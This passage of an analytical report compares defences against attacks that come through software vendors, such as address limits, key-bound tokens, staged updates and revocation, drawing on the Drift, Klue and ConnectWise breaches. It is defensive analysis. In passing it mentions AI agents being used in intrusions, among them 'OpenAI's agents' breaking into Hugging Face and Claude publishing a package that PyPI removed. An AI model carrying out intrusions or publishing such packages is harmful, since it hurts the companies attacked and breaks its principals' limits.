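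Varonis, which sells data security software, recommends giving each background integration its own user account with only the permissions its job requires. Cloudflare now advises companies not to let vendors use administrator accounts. Someone has to work out what each integration needs, fix whatever breaks, and review the permissions when the vendor adds a feature. Limiting permissions to what is needed also does little to restrict a backup service, which needs access to nearly everything.

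Removing unused connections is a simpler way to limit a vendor's access. Klue, which sells information about its customers' competitors, left one in place. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that intruders entered Klue's systems on 11 June 2026 with a long-dormant credential created for a prototype integration that Klue later abandoned. The intruders then altered Klue's code to steal the OAuth tokens customers had given it for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and at least six other services.

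At least five security companies confirmed that the intruders had got into their Salesforce accounts: Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*). Klue could have closed this route by deleting the credential when the project ended and it was no longer needed. Least privilege might also have helped, since an abandoned prototype did not need access to Klue's live systems.

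Unused access is hard to identify. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that accounts left over from old services often have no clear owner. Staff are also reluctant to delete something that another system may depend on. Customers can't remove old credentials from a vendor's systems, either. Huntress could have disconnected Klue from Salesforce at any time, but it had no way to find or delete the forgotten credential in Klue's own systems.

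### Approved addresses in the Drift campaign

A vendor's servers usually connect from a small, stable set of network addresses, so a customer can set Salesforce to accept an integration's token only from those addresses. An intruder who copies the token then can't use it from any other address.

Before the Drift thefts, Okta, which sells sign-in systems to other companies, had connected Drift to its Salesforce system and limited access to approved addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that when the company heard of the thefts, it searched its logs and found attempts to enter its Salesforce system with a stolen Drift token. The attempts failed because they came from an unapproved address. Okta later compared them with technical traces published by Google and confirmed that they were part of the same campaign.

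In one campaign, an intruder used the same kind of token against both Cloudflare and Okta, taking Cloudflare's support records but getting nothing from Okta. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on any of these limits, though the two companies differed in other ways.

Since late 2023, Okta had required its most important SaaS suppliers to support a list of controls, including central login for employees, automatic removal of old accounts, address limits and detailed logs. Most of these could not have blocked the stolen token. Central login, for instance, governs how people sign in, but the intruder was posing as a program. In September 2025, Okta called the address limit the single most important control. By November it was crediting the whole list, an explanation that is less precise and fits more closely with the products Okta sells.

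Security expertise alone evidently doesn't protect a company from its vendors. Okta knows more about sign-in security than most companies do, but Cloudflare is a security company too, and so were the five firms that Poireault names in the Klue case.

The intruder may also have tried harder at some companies than at others. With possibly hundreds of companies to attack in eleven days, the intruder had little reason to persist with one that refused the token. Okta did not say how many attempts it found or whether the intruder tried another route. Cloudflare has not said whether it had address limits at the time, although it recommended them afterwards. If it had them and they failed, address limits alone would not explain why the two companies' outcomes differed.

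Differences like these would normally leave the cause in doubt, but they matter less here because Okta reports that the address was the reason its systems refused the connection. The main weakness is that the account comes only from Okta. Companies are also more likely to publish when their limits work than when they fail.

Okta also escaped the Gainsight thefts and credits the same controls. This is weaker evidence that the controls work, because Okta does not describe any blocked attempt. Its token may not have been in the intruders' old file.

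In *Salesforce*, a set of answers for Gainsight's customers, Krempges (2025) explained that Salesforce noticed the intrusion because requests were arriving from addresses outside Gainsight's approved list. The intruders had used the tokens for about three days before Salesforce revoked them. A customer that had enforced the same list would have refused the first request.

Address limits would probably have helped Klue's customers too. Obsidian Security's *The Trusted Integration That Wasn't* reports that the intruder's logins came from infrastructure quite unlike Klue's. Obsidian sells monitoring for cloud services, but this finding supports a control that customers can set without buying Obsidian's products.

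Restricting access to a list of approved addresses takes considerable work. Okta limited both employees' and programs' access to Salesforce, so it had to route all its staff through a private network with fixed addresses. The vendor has to publish its addresses and keep them current, and Cequence (2025), another security vendor, warns that changing address ranges make such lists hard to maintain. An outdated list cuts off the real integration. Okta says many SaaS providers don't offer the feature. Microsoft's version does not cover applications that many tenants share, so ConnectWise's customers could hardly have used it to protect themselves.

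Sources disagree about whether Salesloft had provided the address range that customers needed to restrict Drift's access. Varonis wrote that the attack would have been much harder if Salesloft had done so, which implies that it had not. Okta says both Salesloft and Gainsight had declared their ranges before the attacks. Okta's account is more convincing, since Okta could not have let Drift in and kept the intruder out without knowing Drift's addresses. But a customer would still have had to look up the range and enter it.

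The limit fails if an intruder sends requests from the vendor's own servers. This was possible with Drift, because the intruders had got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Cloudflare traced most of the activity in its Salesforce system to an address in Amazon's cloud, though it did not connect that address with Drift. A customer that had approved all of Amazon's addresses, rather than only Drift's, would have let the intruders in.

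Even then the limit may help, because an intruder who has to work through the vendor's servers leaves traces there that the vendor may notice. An AI agent would probably discover the refusal within seconds and look for another way in, but trying faster would not get it past the check.

### Tokens bound to a key

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who holds it. Two standards tie a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief needs the key as well as the token.

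The older standard is RFC 8705, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues. When a program opens a secure connection, normally only the server proves its identity with a digital certificate. Under RFC 8705, the program also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The sign-in server ties the token to a hash of that certificate, a short fingerprint computed from it. Whenever someone uses the token, the server that holds the data checks whether the certificate on the current connection matches the fingerprint, and rejects the request if it doesn't.

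The server must ask for the certificate before it has seen the token, so it has to know in advance which connections need a certificate. Campbell and colleagues expect many companies to run protected and ordinary services at separate addresses, which takes more work to set up and maintain.

RFC 9449, usually called DPoP, moves the check into the request itself. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe how it works:

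1. The vendor's program creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one with its request for a token.
2. The sign-in server issues a token that is tied to the public key.
3. For each later request, the program signs a fresh proof with the private key.
4. The server that holds the data checks the signature, and checks that the key and the token belong together. If anything does not match, it refuses.

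In outline, each proof is

proof = Sign(private key; method, web address, time, unique number, hash of token)

The method is the type of request, such as reading or sending data. Because the signature covers the method and the web address, nobody can reuse a proof for a different kind of request or send it to a different service. The time and the unique number let the server recognise an old proof that someone has copied.

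A thief who copies only the token can't use it, even with the help of a fast agent. This protection depends on where the program keeps the private key. If the key is in hardware that never releases it, an intruder can't take it away, but one who can run code on the vendor's server may still be able to have the key sign requests there. Fett and colleagues conclude that, for programs that run in a web browser, there is most likely no feasible defence against this problem at this level except keeping the hostile code out.

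The same intruder could also sign proofs with future timestamps and use them later from somewhere else. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose, but this part of the standard is optional.

Bound tokens might have helped Klue's customers only partly. The intruders could change Klue's code, so they might also have stolen the key the tokens were bound to, or used it within Klue's systems. But they would at least have needed the key as well as the tokens.

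A customer can't switch on either standard alone, because the vendor and the service that holds the data must both support it. Okta has built DPoP into its own products and recommends it, but an IP address limit stopped the Drift token. The case for bound keys therefore rests on their sound design rather than on a known attack that they stopped.

### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires soon is less useful to a thief, especially one who works slowly. If a vendor replaces a credential on a fixed schedule and someone steals it at a random moment, it will keep working, on average, for half the time between replacements. That is 15 days under the monthly schedule CISA recommended to Commvault's customers, and three and a half days under the weekly schedule Cloudflare adopted after the Drift theft.

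Replacing tokens weekly or monthly would have prevented most of the Gainsight thefts, because the intruders waited 25 days between testing their tokens and using them. With weekly replacement, all the tokens that worked in the test would have expired by then, while with monthly replacement about one in six would still have worked.

Short token lifetimes provide almost no benefit against a fast attacker. Copying Cloudflare's support records took just over three minutes. If someone steals a one-hour token at a random point in its lifetime, there is about a 94% chance that enough time remains for such an export. No practical lifetime is short enough to prevent it. Short lifetimes mainly keep thieves from stockpiling credentials, but AI agents may make stockpiles less common by sorting and using stolen credentials soon after the theft.

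A one-hour limit on access tokens does little if a thief can also use a stolen renewal token to keep getting new access tokens. DPoP binds renewal tokens to a key for programs that have no credential of their own. A vendor's server normally has a credential, and DPoP relies on it to protect renewal. An intruder may well take both the credential and the renewal token if they are stored in the same place.

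Replacing credentials by hand is tedious, and people miss some, as Grafana Labs did after the TanStack worm. Automatic replacement solves this but can interrupt integrations.

### Separate credentials for each customer

In the ConnectWise attack, intruders tried the vendor's application credentials in more than 2,250 tenants. If each customer has its own credential, a leaked credential gives access to only one tenant. In the model of reach and revocation, this reduces N, the number of customers whose tenants a credential can access, to one, so the intruder's speed hardly matters.

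Vendors tend to store all their customers' credentials together. Drift, Gainsight and Klue already held a different OAuth token for each customer, and intruders took whole collections of them. Separate credentials protect customers from the leak of a single secret, but they protect against a break-in at the vendor only if the vendor also stores them apart, so that no one system or administrator can read them all.

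Some vendors go further and separate their customers' systems. In *Securing SaaS in financial services* (2025), Zafin offers each bank its own tenancy, with encryption the bank controls. That probably costs more to run than a shared system, and a small firm may not find a vendor willing to do it. Keepit's custom applications are a cheaper version for Microsoft 365, but the customer has to register and maintain them. In either case, the vendor's staff still need a way to maintain every customer's system, and an intruder could look for that instead.

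### Secrets in support records

The support requests that the Drift intruder copied from Cloudflare contained 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own service. Keeping secrets out of such records prevents an intruder from stealing them there, however fast the intruder works. It also removes material that agents would be good at sorting.

McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's advice to its clients, recommends keeping passwords and keys out of ordinary support channels, or encrypting them separately before sending them. This is sensible, but it relies on people remembering to do so while they hurry to fix a fault. Cloudflare's customers sent it secrets even though it never asked for them.

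A vendor can instead scan messages as they arrive and delete anything that looks like a key. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote scanning tools that found tokens by their format and by how random they looked. Running a similar search on the day each message arrived would have left the intruder much less to take. But Cloudflare was looking for its own tokens, and a customer may just as easily paste in a key for another company's service. Scanners also miss ordinary passwords, which can look like any other word, and sometimes delete text that an engineer needs.

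According to Poireault, Huntress thought the Klue intruders might have taken business names, contact details, subscriptions and sales messages. This information can help someone write a convincing fake message, although it doesn't give direct access to another system. Jamf warned its customers to expect people posing as its employees.

### New packages and staged updates

Waiting a few days before installing a new version of a package gives other people time to find out whether it is malicious. Trigger.dev adopted a three-day wait after the November 2025 worm. That would have been long enough to avoid most of the recent package attacks, because people usually found the infected versions within hours.

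The machines that install new versions at once take the risk for everyone else, but some of them can be security companies' scanners, which download new packages automatically, rather than careless customers' machines. PyPI also runs its own checks, and these removed the package that Claude published about an hour after it went up. Waiting therefore still works if most customers do it, as long as somebody inspects the new versions in the meantime.

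Unlike short-lived credentials, a waiting period before installing updates works well against fast attackers, because a worm that spreads within minutes attracts attention within hours. It works less well against patient intruders. SolarWinds' customers could have waited three days, or three months, and still installed a tampered update that nobody had detected. Waiting also delays urgent repairs. N-able issued emergency fixes while attackers were breaking into N-central servers, and a customer that waited three days to install them would have stayed exposed. Companies therefore need a way to make exceptions for urgent fixes, but an attacker may try to pass off a malicious update as one.

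Staged updates apply the same idea on the vendor's side. The vendor sends an update to a small share of machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to more. The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which was an accident, shows what can happen without staging. The company sent a faulty configuration file for its security software to customers' Windows machines all at once, and the machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had malfunctioned, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand.

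If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since said that it releases such files in stages. It had a reason not to do so before, since the software uses these files to recognise new attacks, and customers in the last stage wait longest for that protection.

The CrowdStrike failure involved no intruder, and the fault was obvious. An intruder who controlled the same channel could do similar damage on purpose. Releasing updates in stages would help if the damage showed immediately, but it would not have revealed the spying code in SolarWinds' updates, which left the product working normally. If the vendor's server decides when each group gets an update, an intruder who has taken over that server may be able to skip the delays between groups. A delay that the customer's own machines enforce is harder to bypass.

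Staged updates would not have stopped the Kaseya attackers, who sent commands through customers' management servers. To limit that kind of attack, a management tool would have to restrict how many machines one command can reach at a time, but managed service providers buy such tools largely to reach many machines at once.

### JPMorgan Chase's letter to its suppliers

In April 2025, four months before the Drift thefts, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer argued in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) that the way cloud services connect to one another is the problem. He wrote that companies used to keep outsiders away from their internal systems with several layers of separation, but an integration now links an outside service directly to sensitive data. His example is an AI tool that reads a company's email to arrange meetings. The tool saves time when it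 works properly, but anyone who takes it over can read the email too.

Opet's central objection is that these connections merge the check on who is asking with the check on what they may do. Anyone holding an ordinary OAuth token passes both, so an attacker needs to steal only the token. Opet also warned that many companies depend on the same few providers, and that competition pushes those providers to release features before they are secure. Over three years, JPMorgan Chase had cut off several suppliers after incidents in their systems.

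He asked suppliers for secure default settings and for continuous proof, rather than yearly compliance checks, that their controls work. He also named alternatives to the usual arrangement. Customers could run the software themselves or have the vendor run it inside the customer's own cloud account. Vendors could also process data in protected hardware, a technique called confidential computing. He wrote that the most effective first step, until better solutions exist, is to reject these integrations.

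The Drift campaign bore out much of this within months. Opet was less persuasive in writing that software used to run in many different environments, which limited the scale of any one breach. SolarWinds' customers ran Orion on their own servers, and one tampered update still reached up to 18,000 of them. The Kaseya attackers broke into servers that customers ran themselves, while Kaseya found no evidence of harm to customers on the servers it hosted. With self-hosting, the vendor no longer stores customers' data, but customers still receive its updates and have to install the patches themselves.

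The letter had a mixed reception. SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve*, a sympathetic commentary, suggested that Opet had voiced a frustration many security leaders shared. Analysts quoted in a press report that CISO2CISO republished could not tell what he was asking for. Their confusion was reasonable, because Opet called for "sophisticated authorization methods" without mentioning address limits or either of the standards for binding tokens to keys. Suppliers tended to agree with him in public. Zafin presented its separate tenancies as an answer to the letter, and TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience*, written from the suppliers' side, found his concerns unsurprising.

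It is still unclear who would pay for these limits, or how much convenience customers would give up. A bank the size of JPMorgan Chase can refuse a product or demand its own installation, but the eighty-person firm with a backup service cannot do either. If it rejected every integration with broad access, it would have no backup. Opet did not want companies to abandon cloud services altogether. According to GARP (2025), he acknowledged on LinkedIn that these services had delivered real value.

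The bank's changes to its own rules were more cautious than the letter. In December 2025 it published changes to the controls it requires of suppliers. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) updates its identity rules on second login steps, password resets and shared accounts. These changes protect people's logins, but the Drift intruder didn't need a person's login. The bank left its rules on third-party software unchanged from 2024.

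### Evidence for each practice

The ratings below concern attacks that come through a vendor. A weak rating means few cases have tested the practice, but it may still be worth adopting.

| Practice | Does it hold against a fast attacker? | Main way it fails | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | The vendor's job needs broad access, as backup does | Moderate: missing permissions blocked two of Storm-2949's attempts |
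| Removing unused connections | Yes | Nobody knows what is unused, or it is inside the vendor | Moderate: the Klue intruders got in with a forgotten credential |
| Approved addresses | Yes | The intruder works from the vendor's own servers | Fairly strong: Okta reports that its limit stopped a stolen Drift token |
| Tokens bound to a key | Yes | The intruder can use the key on the vendor's server | Weak: a sound design, but no known attack that it stopped |
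| Short-lived credentials | Hardly: an export can take three minutes | The thief also has a way to renew them | Moderate against old tokens, as in the Gainsight case; weak against quick thefts |
| Separate credentials for each customer | Yes, if one credential leaks | The vendor stores them all together | Weak: Drift's tokens were separate, and the intruder took many of them |
| No secrets in support records | Yes | Customers paste them in anyway | Moderate: 104 tokens were exposed at Cloudflare, with no known misuse |
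| Delayed installation of packages | Yes, if others spot the attack during the wait | A hidden change outlasts the wait; urgent fixes arrive late | Fairly strong for worms, none for hidden tampering |
| Staged updates | Yes, if the damage shows at once | The change is hidden, or the intruder controls the stages | Strong for accidents such as CrowdStrike's, weak for attacks |

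## Detection, revocation and shutdown

When limits set in advance fail to stop an intruder, someone has to notice the misuse, decide that it is hostile and stop it. ConnectWise publicly logged how it did this in October 2026, so outsiders can follow most of its response hour by hour.

### ConnectWise's shutdown

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October, 03:44 | A ConnectWise application gains greater powers in one customer's tenant |
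| 15 October, 06:13 to 08:34 | The intruders sign in to one tenant after another |
| 16 October, 17:47 | ConnectWise publishes its first notice |
| 17 October, 05:00 to 07:00 | ConnectWise shuts off Cloud Backup and disables seven application identities |
| 19 October | ConnectWise finishes resetting every account and credential in the affected environment |
| 28 October, 16:00 | Backups and restores begin to return |
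| 19 November | The last functions return |

Coker dates ConnectWise's discovery to 15 October, but ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) gives 14 October. Both dates may refer to the same night, because at 03:44 UTC on 15 October it was still the 14th across the mainland United States. If ConnectWise knew before 03:44 UTC, it had a chance to revoke the credentials before the main series of sign-ins began.

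The first notice came 33 hours after those sign-ins ended. It described "attempts" at unauthorised access and told customers that containment measures were in place, but ConnectWise did not begin shutting off the application for another 11 hours. A customer who believed the notice might have waited, even though an administrator could have switched off the application in the customer's own tenant immediately.

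David Raissipour, ConnectWise's technology chief, blames the speed of the attack. He told Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, that signs of an intrusion that used to build up over hours now come in bursts of seconds, and that people reading logs cannot keep up. This fits the sign-ins, which lasted less than two and a half hours, but it explains less of the two days that passed before the shutdown. ConnectWise spent part of that time deciding whether to cut off a service that thousands of firms relied on, and reading logs faster would not have settled that question. Raissipour also has a product to promote, because ConnectWise is building its own tool to detect misuse of application credentials, as Burke (2026) reports in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*.

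Raissipour told Haranas (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack*, that ConnectWise saw some further attempts after revoking the credentials and that all of them failed.

ConnectWise also suspended two connected services, SaaS Security and Cloud Management. Raissipour called this a precaution and said the company had seen no hostile activity there. However, *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) reports that Huntress had seen hostile activity involving Cloud Management applications as well as Cloud Backup. The precaution was therefore probably necessary. The activity took place in customers' tenants, which ConnectWise can't see into, so the company could easily have missed it.

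### The cost of switching off a backup service

More than 2,300 of ConnectWise's partners, most of them managed service providers, lost Cloud Backup for 11 days. The service made no new copies, and nobody could restore old ones. A client hit by ransomware during that time would have been unable to restore its backups, even though they were intact. The service will never have copies of files created and deleted during the gap. The suspension of SaaS Security also left providers without a monitoring and alerting tool while they were searching for an intruder.

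Kovar reported on 29 October that the service was back online, but reports, exports and billing took another three weeks to return. Cloud Backup runs on more than 4,000 separate services in Microsoft's cloud, and ConnectWise had to replace certificates across them. It then waited a couple of extra days for Microsoft to register a new application. The old one was in SkyKick's name, and Microsoft wanted to be sure that ConnectWise was not a scammer posing as SkyKick.

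Microsoft had good reason to check. ConnectWise was about to ask thousands of administrators to approve an unfamiliar application with access to all their mail, and a criminal could have sent much the same request.

ConnectWise could not reconnect the tenants itself. An administrator had to approve the new application in each one, which Raissipour said took five to ten minutes. A provider with a hundred clients would need 8 to 17 hours, and would then have to check that each client's backups were running again. ConnectWise held back its automatic warnings until late in the process so that the first thing its partners received would not be hundreds of thousands of messages about missed backups.

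The new application has no stored secret for an intruder to copy. Microsoft's sign-in system issues it short-lived tokens based on a trust relationship set up beforehand. That should make theft harder, although an intruder who controls the system that Microsoft trusts might still get tokens.

A smaller revocation in November went more smoothly. Microsoft had fixed a flaw in one of its cloud services that might have exposed stored keys, but the fix did not cancel any keys already taken. ConnectWise found no sign of misuse but replaced the keys that partners' programs use to order and bill for backups. Partners had to collect new keys and update each program, and some automated work may have stopped until they did. The backups themselves used different credentials.

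### Access that survives revocation

Revoking ConnectWise's credentials did not remove any access the intruders had added inside customers' tenants. Raissipour told Burke that the revocation "does not mean partners are safe." Intruders can add credentials to other applications, create accounts, give themselves more powerful roles or set a mailbox to forward its mail.

Microsoft said that Storm-0940 had gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of many organisations in its wider campaign (quoted in Greig). Palmer (2026) reports in *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* that the intruder took the role of Global Administrator, the most powerful in Microsoft 365, in one ConnectWise customer's tenant, then tried to change the permissions of other applications, including the service provider's management tool and Huntress's security product. Control of the security product might have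 let the intruder keep defenders from seeing its activity. A management tool may have access to a provider's other clients, so a change there could have spread the intrusion well beyond the tenants that used Cloud Backup.

Intruders have done something similar on ordinary computers. In the summer 2026 attacks on N‑central, they installed a separate connection on some of the machines they reached, according to N‑able's *N‑central Security Update* (2026). The connection let them back into the customer's network after N‑able's customers had revoked the intruders' access to the management server.

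ConnectWise could not search for such changes. The intruders had used its credentials to connect directly to Microsoft, bypassing ConnectWise's systems, and the records of their activity were in each customer's tenant, which Raissipour acknowledged ConnectWise cannot see. The company told customers that even if it had found nothing, this did not guarantee that nothing had happened. Its statement that it had seen no successful hostile activity since 17 October covers only the systems it monitors.

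The providers and their clients therefore had to do the search, and they had little time. Microsoft normally keeps sign-in records for seven days on its free identity-management plan and for 30 days on its paid plans, and upgrading later does not restore deleted records. Records of the 15 October sign-ins would have begun to disappear from free-plan tenants on 22 October. ConnectWise published its detailed search guide early on 18 October and began live training sessions on 20 October, so some small firms had about four days to save the evidence, or two if they waited for the training.

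Even complete records may not show what the intruder took, because a backup application normally reads everything. Keith Nelson, who runs the provider Vistem Solutions, told Burke that he has a full-time employee watching the logs and that smaller firms can't afford one. Robert Cioffi, whose firm Progressive Computing lost the systems of all 80 of its clients to ransomware in the Kaseya attack, needed only several hours to establish that this attack had not affected them. But his firm had hardly used SkyKick, and Huntress had told it about the one client with a connection, and that connection was already disabled. He expected a full understanding of what had happened to take weeks or months.

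ConnectWise ran its training sessions every two hours, day and night, and promised scripts to speed up the search. It would not search its customers' tenants itself because the customers had not authorised it to do so. This limit is reasonable, since a vendor that could inspect and repair every tenant would need even more access than the backup service had.

### Drift, Cathedral and ConnectWise compared

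Salesloft and Salesforce took 12 days from the first known theft to cancel the Drift tokens. ConnectWise took about two days, and Anthropic closed off Cathedral's access the same day. Much of the difference came from who could see the misuse and who would be hurt by losing access.

As the customer, Anthropic could disable the vendors' software without asking anyone, and only its own staff lost the use of it. Its own monitoring had also flagged some of the activity. Salesloft could see little of what the intruder did in Salesforce, and a shutdown would affect hundreds of companies. ConnectWise was in much the same position but acted faster, perhaps because Microsoft and Huntress were watching the customers' side and because the intruders' activity was so conspicuous.

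A customer can therefore often act sooner than its vendor if it can see the connection and switch it off, but few small firms can do both. Anthropic acted quickly in a test by people who then reported themselves, so it may not have had to look for hidden accounts. It did complain, however, that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its own actions.

In both the Drift and ConnectWise cases, revocation helped customers the intruder had not yet reached much more than it helped those already affected.

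### Rules that suspend an application

A program can watch for unusual behaviour and suspend an application without waiting for a person. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the backup application normally connected from Microsoft's own cloud, but the intruders used a hosting company's address. A rule that suspended the application whenever it signed in from somewhere new could have acted on the intruders' first sign-in.

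The pattern across customers was even clearer, but each customer saw only its own sign-ins, and ConnectWise saw none. Microsoft could see them all because it runs the sign-in system, just as Salesforce was best placed to notice the misuse of Gainsight's tokens. Huntress could see part of the pattern because it reviews sign-ins for more than 10,000 tenants with ConnectWise applications. Automatic suspension by the company that runs the sign-in system would probably protect most customers.

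Other warning signs are much less reliable. Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles in about 50 organisations, which looks like a typical attack. Zorz reports that the software label on these events matched ConnectWise's own, so they were probably the company's normal automation, though ConnectWise had not confirmed this. Only one case was clearly hostile, so if the others were harmless, a rule suspending every application that did this would have been right about one time in fifty.

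The address rule would have done far better in this attack, but we don't know how often it raises false alarms in normal use. Vendors move their servers, which could trigger false alarms, and an intruder could evade the rule by renting a machine in the same cloud as the vendor. ConnectWise warned its customers not to assume that activity from a Microsoft address was legitimate.

Even a small error rate adds up across many customers. Suppose a rule monitors 10,000 tenants and wrongly suspends the application in one of every thousand each day. That makes ten wrong suspensions a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose also that one real attack a year reaches 173 tenants, the number Huntress eventually confirmed in the ConnectWise case. Even if the rule caught all of them, fewer than 5% of its suspensions would be correct.

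That could still be worthwhile. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a suspension would prevent and D the harm of suspending the service by mistake, automatic suspension does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

With p at 4.5%, H must be at least 21 times as large as D. This condition probably holds for a backup service, because mistakenly pausing one tenant for an hour delays some copies, while an intruder could read all of a firm's mail in that hour. It might not hold for a telephone system, a login service or a remote management tool in the middle of an emergency repair. It would hardly ever hold for shutting down the whole service on a single alarm, given that ConnectWise's customers went 11 days without backups.

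D also depends on how easily people can reverse the step. An administrator can disable an application in one tenant with a single setting and turn it back on later. ConnectWise advised customers to disable the application rather than delete it, and disabling it also preserves the evidence. Revoking the vendor's shared credentials was harder to undo, because it led to a new application that needed separate approval in every tenant. An automatic rule should therefore begin by disabling the application in the tenants where the alarm sounded, and a person who has seen several alarms should decide on a full shutdown.

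When false alarms are frequent, customers also learn to ignore alarms or add exceptions. When security software correctly blocked the 3CX app in 2023, one customer assumed the alarm was false. Vendors' promises of few false alarms are hard to check because vendors seldom publish how many real attacks their rules missed and how many legitimate applications they blocked over the same period.

### Alerts that services send to one another

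An alarm in the first customer's tenant at 03:44 could have protected the others only if word of it had reached Microsoft or ConnectWise in time. ConnectWise later told its partners about the attack by email, by phone, and on its website, LinkedIn and Reddit. It then asked resellers and distributors to pass the guidance on to whoever administered each tenant. No program could have acted on most of these messages, and each person in the chain added a delay.

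The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in, has published the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending such warnings between computers. One service agrees to send security alerts to another. Each alert is a digitally signed message containing what happened and whom or what it concerns, such as a user or an application. The receiving service checks the signature and decides what to do. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines common alerts, for example that a session should end, a credential has changed or a device no longer meets a company's security rules.

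CAEP could help with access tokens that outlast a revoked credential, a risk that ConnectWise mentioned after its shutdown. If the service that holds the data receives an alert, it can refuse the token immediately instead of waiting for it to expire.

This would be of limited help against an attack through a vendor, because most of CAEP's alerts were designed for people's sessions and devices, not for an application that signs in as itself. The standard also only transmits alerts, so someone must detect the attack first. Salesloft could not have sent an alert about Drift until it knew about the thefts, and an alert after 12 days would have been far too late, even if it reached other services quickly. The receiving service must also be willing to act on another company's alerts. An intruder who took over a trusted sender might send false alerts to shut down many customers' services, or suppress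 real ones.

No public account of the Drift, Gainsight or ConnectWise responses describes these standards stopping an intruder. Their purpose is sound, but as with tokens bound to a key, the reason to expect them to help against this kind of attack is their design rather than a record of success.

### AI agents used by defenders

An AI agent might investigate an alarm as an analyst would, but within a minute, making it faster than a person and less crude than a fixed rule. In the ConnectWise case, it could have compared the new administrator roles with the vendor's usual software label, the source address and the tenant's earlier records, and suspended the application only where the roles did not fit.

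The best public example of using AI defensively is Hugging Face's response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. AI helped the company notice and understand the attack, but shutting the intruders out still took days. ConnectWise says it has added agents to its own security monitoring products, but Raissipour did not say whether they helped detect the October attack.

Agents may be better suited to searching tenants after a revocation than to deciding when to cut off a service. The work is repetitive, the records differ from tenant to tenant, and small providers lack the staff for it. A wrong answer also does less harm, because a person can check a suspicious credential before removing it. If an agent took three minutes per tenant, twenty agents could search 2,250 tenants in under six hours, well before even the free plan's records expired. However, each customer would first have to give the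 agents access to its logs.

The better version of ARTEMIS, the attacking agent that Lin and colleagues tested, was wrong in nearly one finding out of five. An agent that was wrong that often about alarms should not shut down services unsupervised. Judging alarms is a different task from finding weaknesses, however, and newer models are stronger. There are few comparable public measurements of agents that handle live alarms. A useful trial would give an agent and a team of analysts the same mixture of real intrusions and ordinary vendor activity, then compare what they missed, what they wrongly stopped and how long they took.

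Using a defensive agent also gives another vendor broad access. To suspend applications and remove credentials, the agent needs administrative powers in every tenant it protects, and an intruder who took it over could use those powers against all of them. The ConnectWise intruder tried to alter Huntress's application, so this risk is more than theoretical. An agent that could disable an application but not grant permissions or read mail would be much less useful to an intruder.

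### What still works at each stage

Only an automatic response is fast enough against the first sign-ins. Kapko quotes Microsoft saying that the attack's pace left defenders little time to detect and respond. At the slower rate of 16 tenants a minute, a rule at Microsoft that took one minute to suspend the application would have spared more than 99% of the 2,250 tenants. An analyst who needed an hour would have spared a little over half, so a quick human response could still have helped in this case. It would be useless against an intruder who didn't pause between tenants.

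In the next stage, when the intruder is inside a tenant and adding credentials or roles, the defender has minutes or perhaps a few hours to respond. Besides suspending the original application, the defender now has to cancel the tokens already issued and block or reverse changes to powerful roles. Software can do this in the clearest cases, such as when a backup application makes itself Global Administrator, a role it doesn't need.

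People can still decide quickly enough to shut down a whole service if the vendor has agreed beforehand who may order the shutdown and on what evidence. ConnectWise's shutdown, after two days, came too late to protect the tenants in the main series of sign-ins, but it prevented the intruders from returning with the same credentials. A vendor can shorten the delay by rehearsing the shutdown and preparing a replacement application in advance. Having a replacement ready would also have shortened the 11 days without backups.

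The attacker's speed affects the search for leftover access least. A credential that an agent added in two seconds is no harder to find than one that a person took an hour to add, although the agent may have added many more. Storm-0940 usually steals data over long periods, so finding its access after a week could still prevent months of spying. The search has to happen before the logs are deleted, and a customer can cheaply extend that deadline by storing copies elsewhere before an attack.

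## Audits, contracts and law

A vendor decides whether to store credentials separately or rehearse a shutdown, but its customers bear much of the harm if it does neither. Customers try to influence these decisions through questionnaires, audits and contracts, and governments through law. These measures work over months or years, so they help against an attacker who needs only minutes mainly by changing what the vendor does before the attack.

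### Questionnaires and audit reports

A security questionnaire is a list of questions, often a hundred or more, that a customer sends to a vendor before signing a contract. The vendor states whether it encrypts data, how quickly it installs patches and so on, and the customer usually can't check the answers. Even an honest answer covers only what the vendor knows. Klue had left the credential from its abandoned prototype in place for so long that probably nobody there would have thought to mention it.

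In the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, only 14% of businesses said they had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 7% had looked at their wider supply chain.

A customer's questions to a vendor have more effect when the customer refuses to buy without the right answers. Okta had required its main suppliers to support limits on which IP addresses can use a token, and such a limit later blocked the use of a stolen Drift token. This is the best evidence that a purchasing rule can help prevent a theft, although Okta also had to set up the limit itself, and Drift may have published its IP addresses without pressure from Okta.

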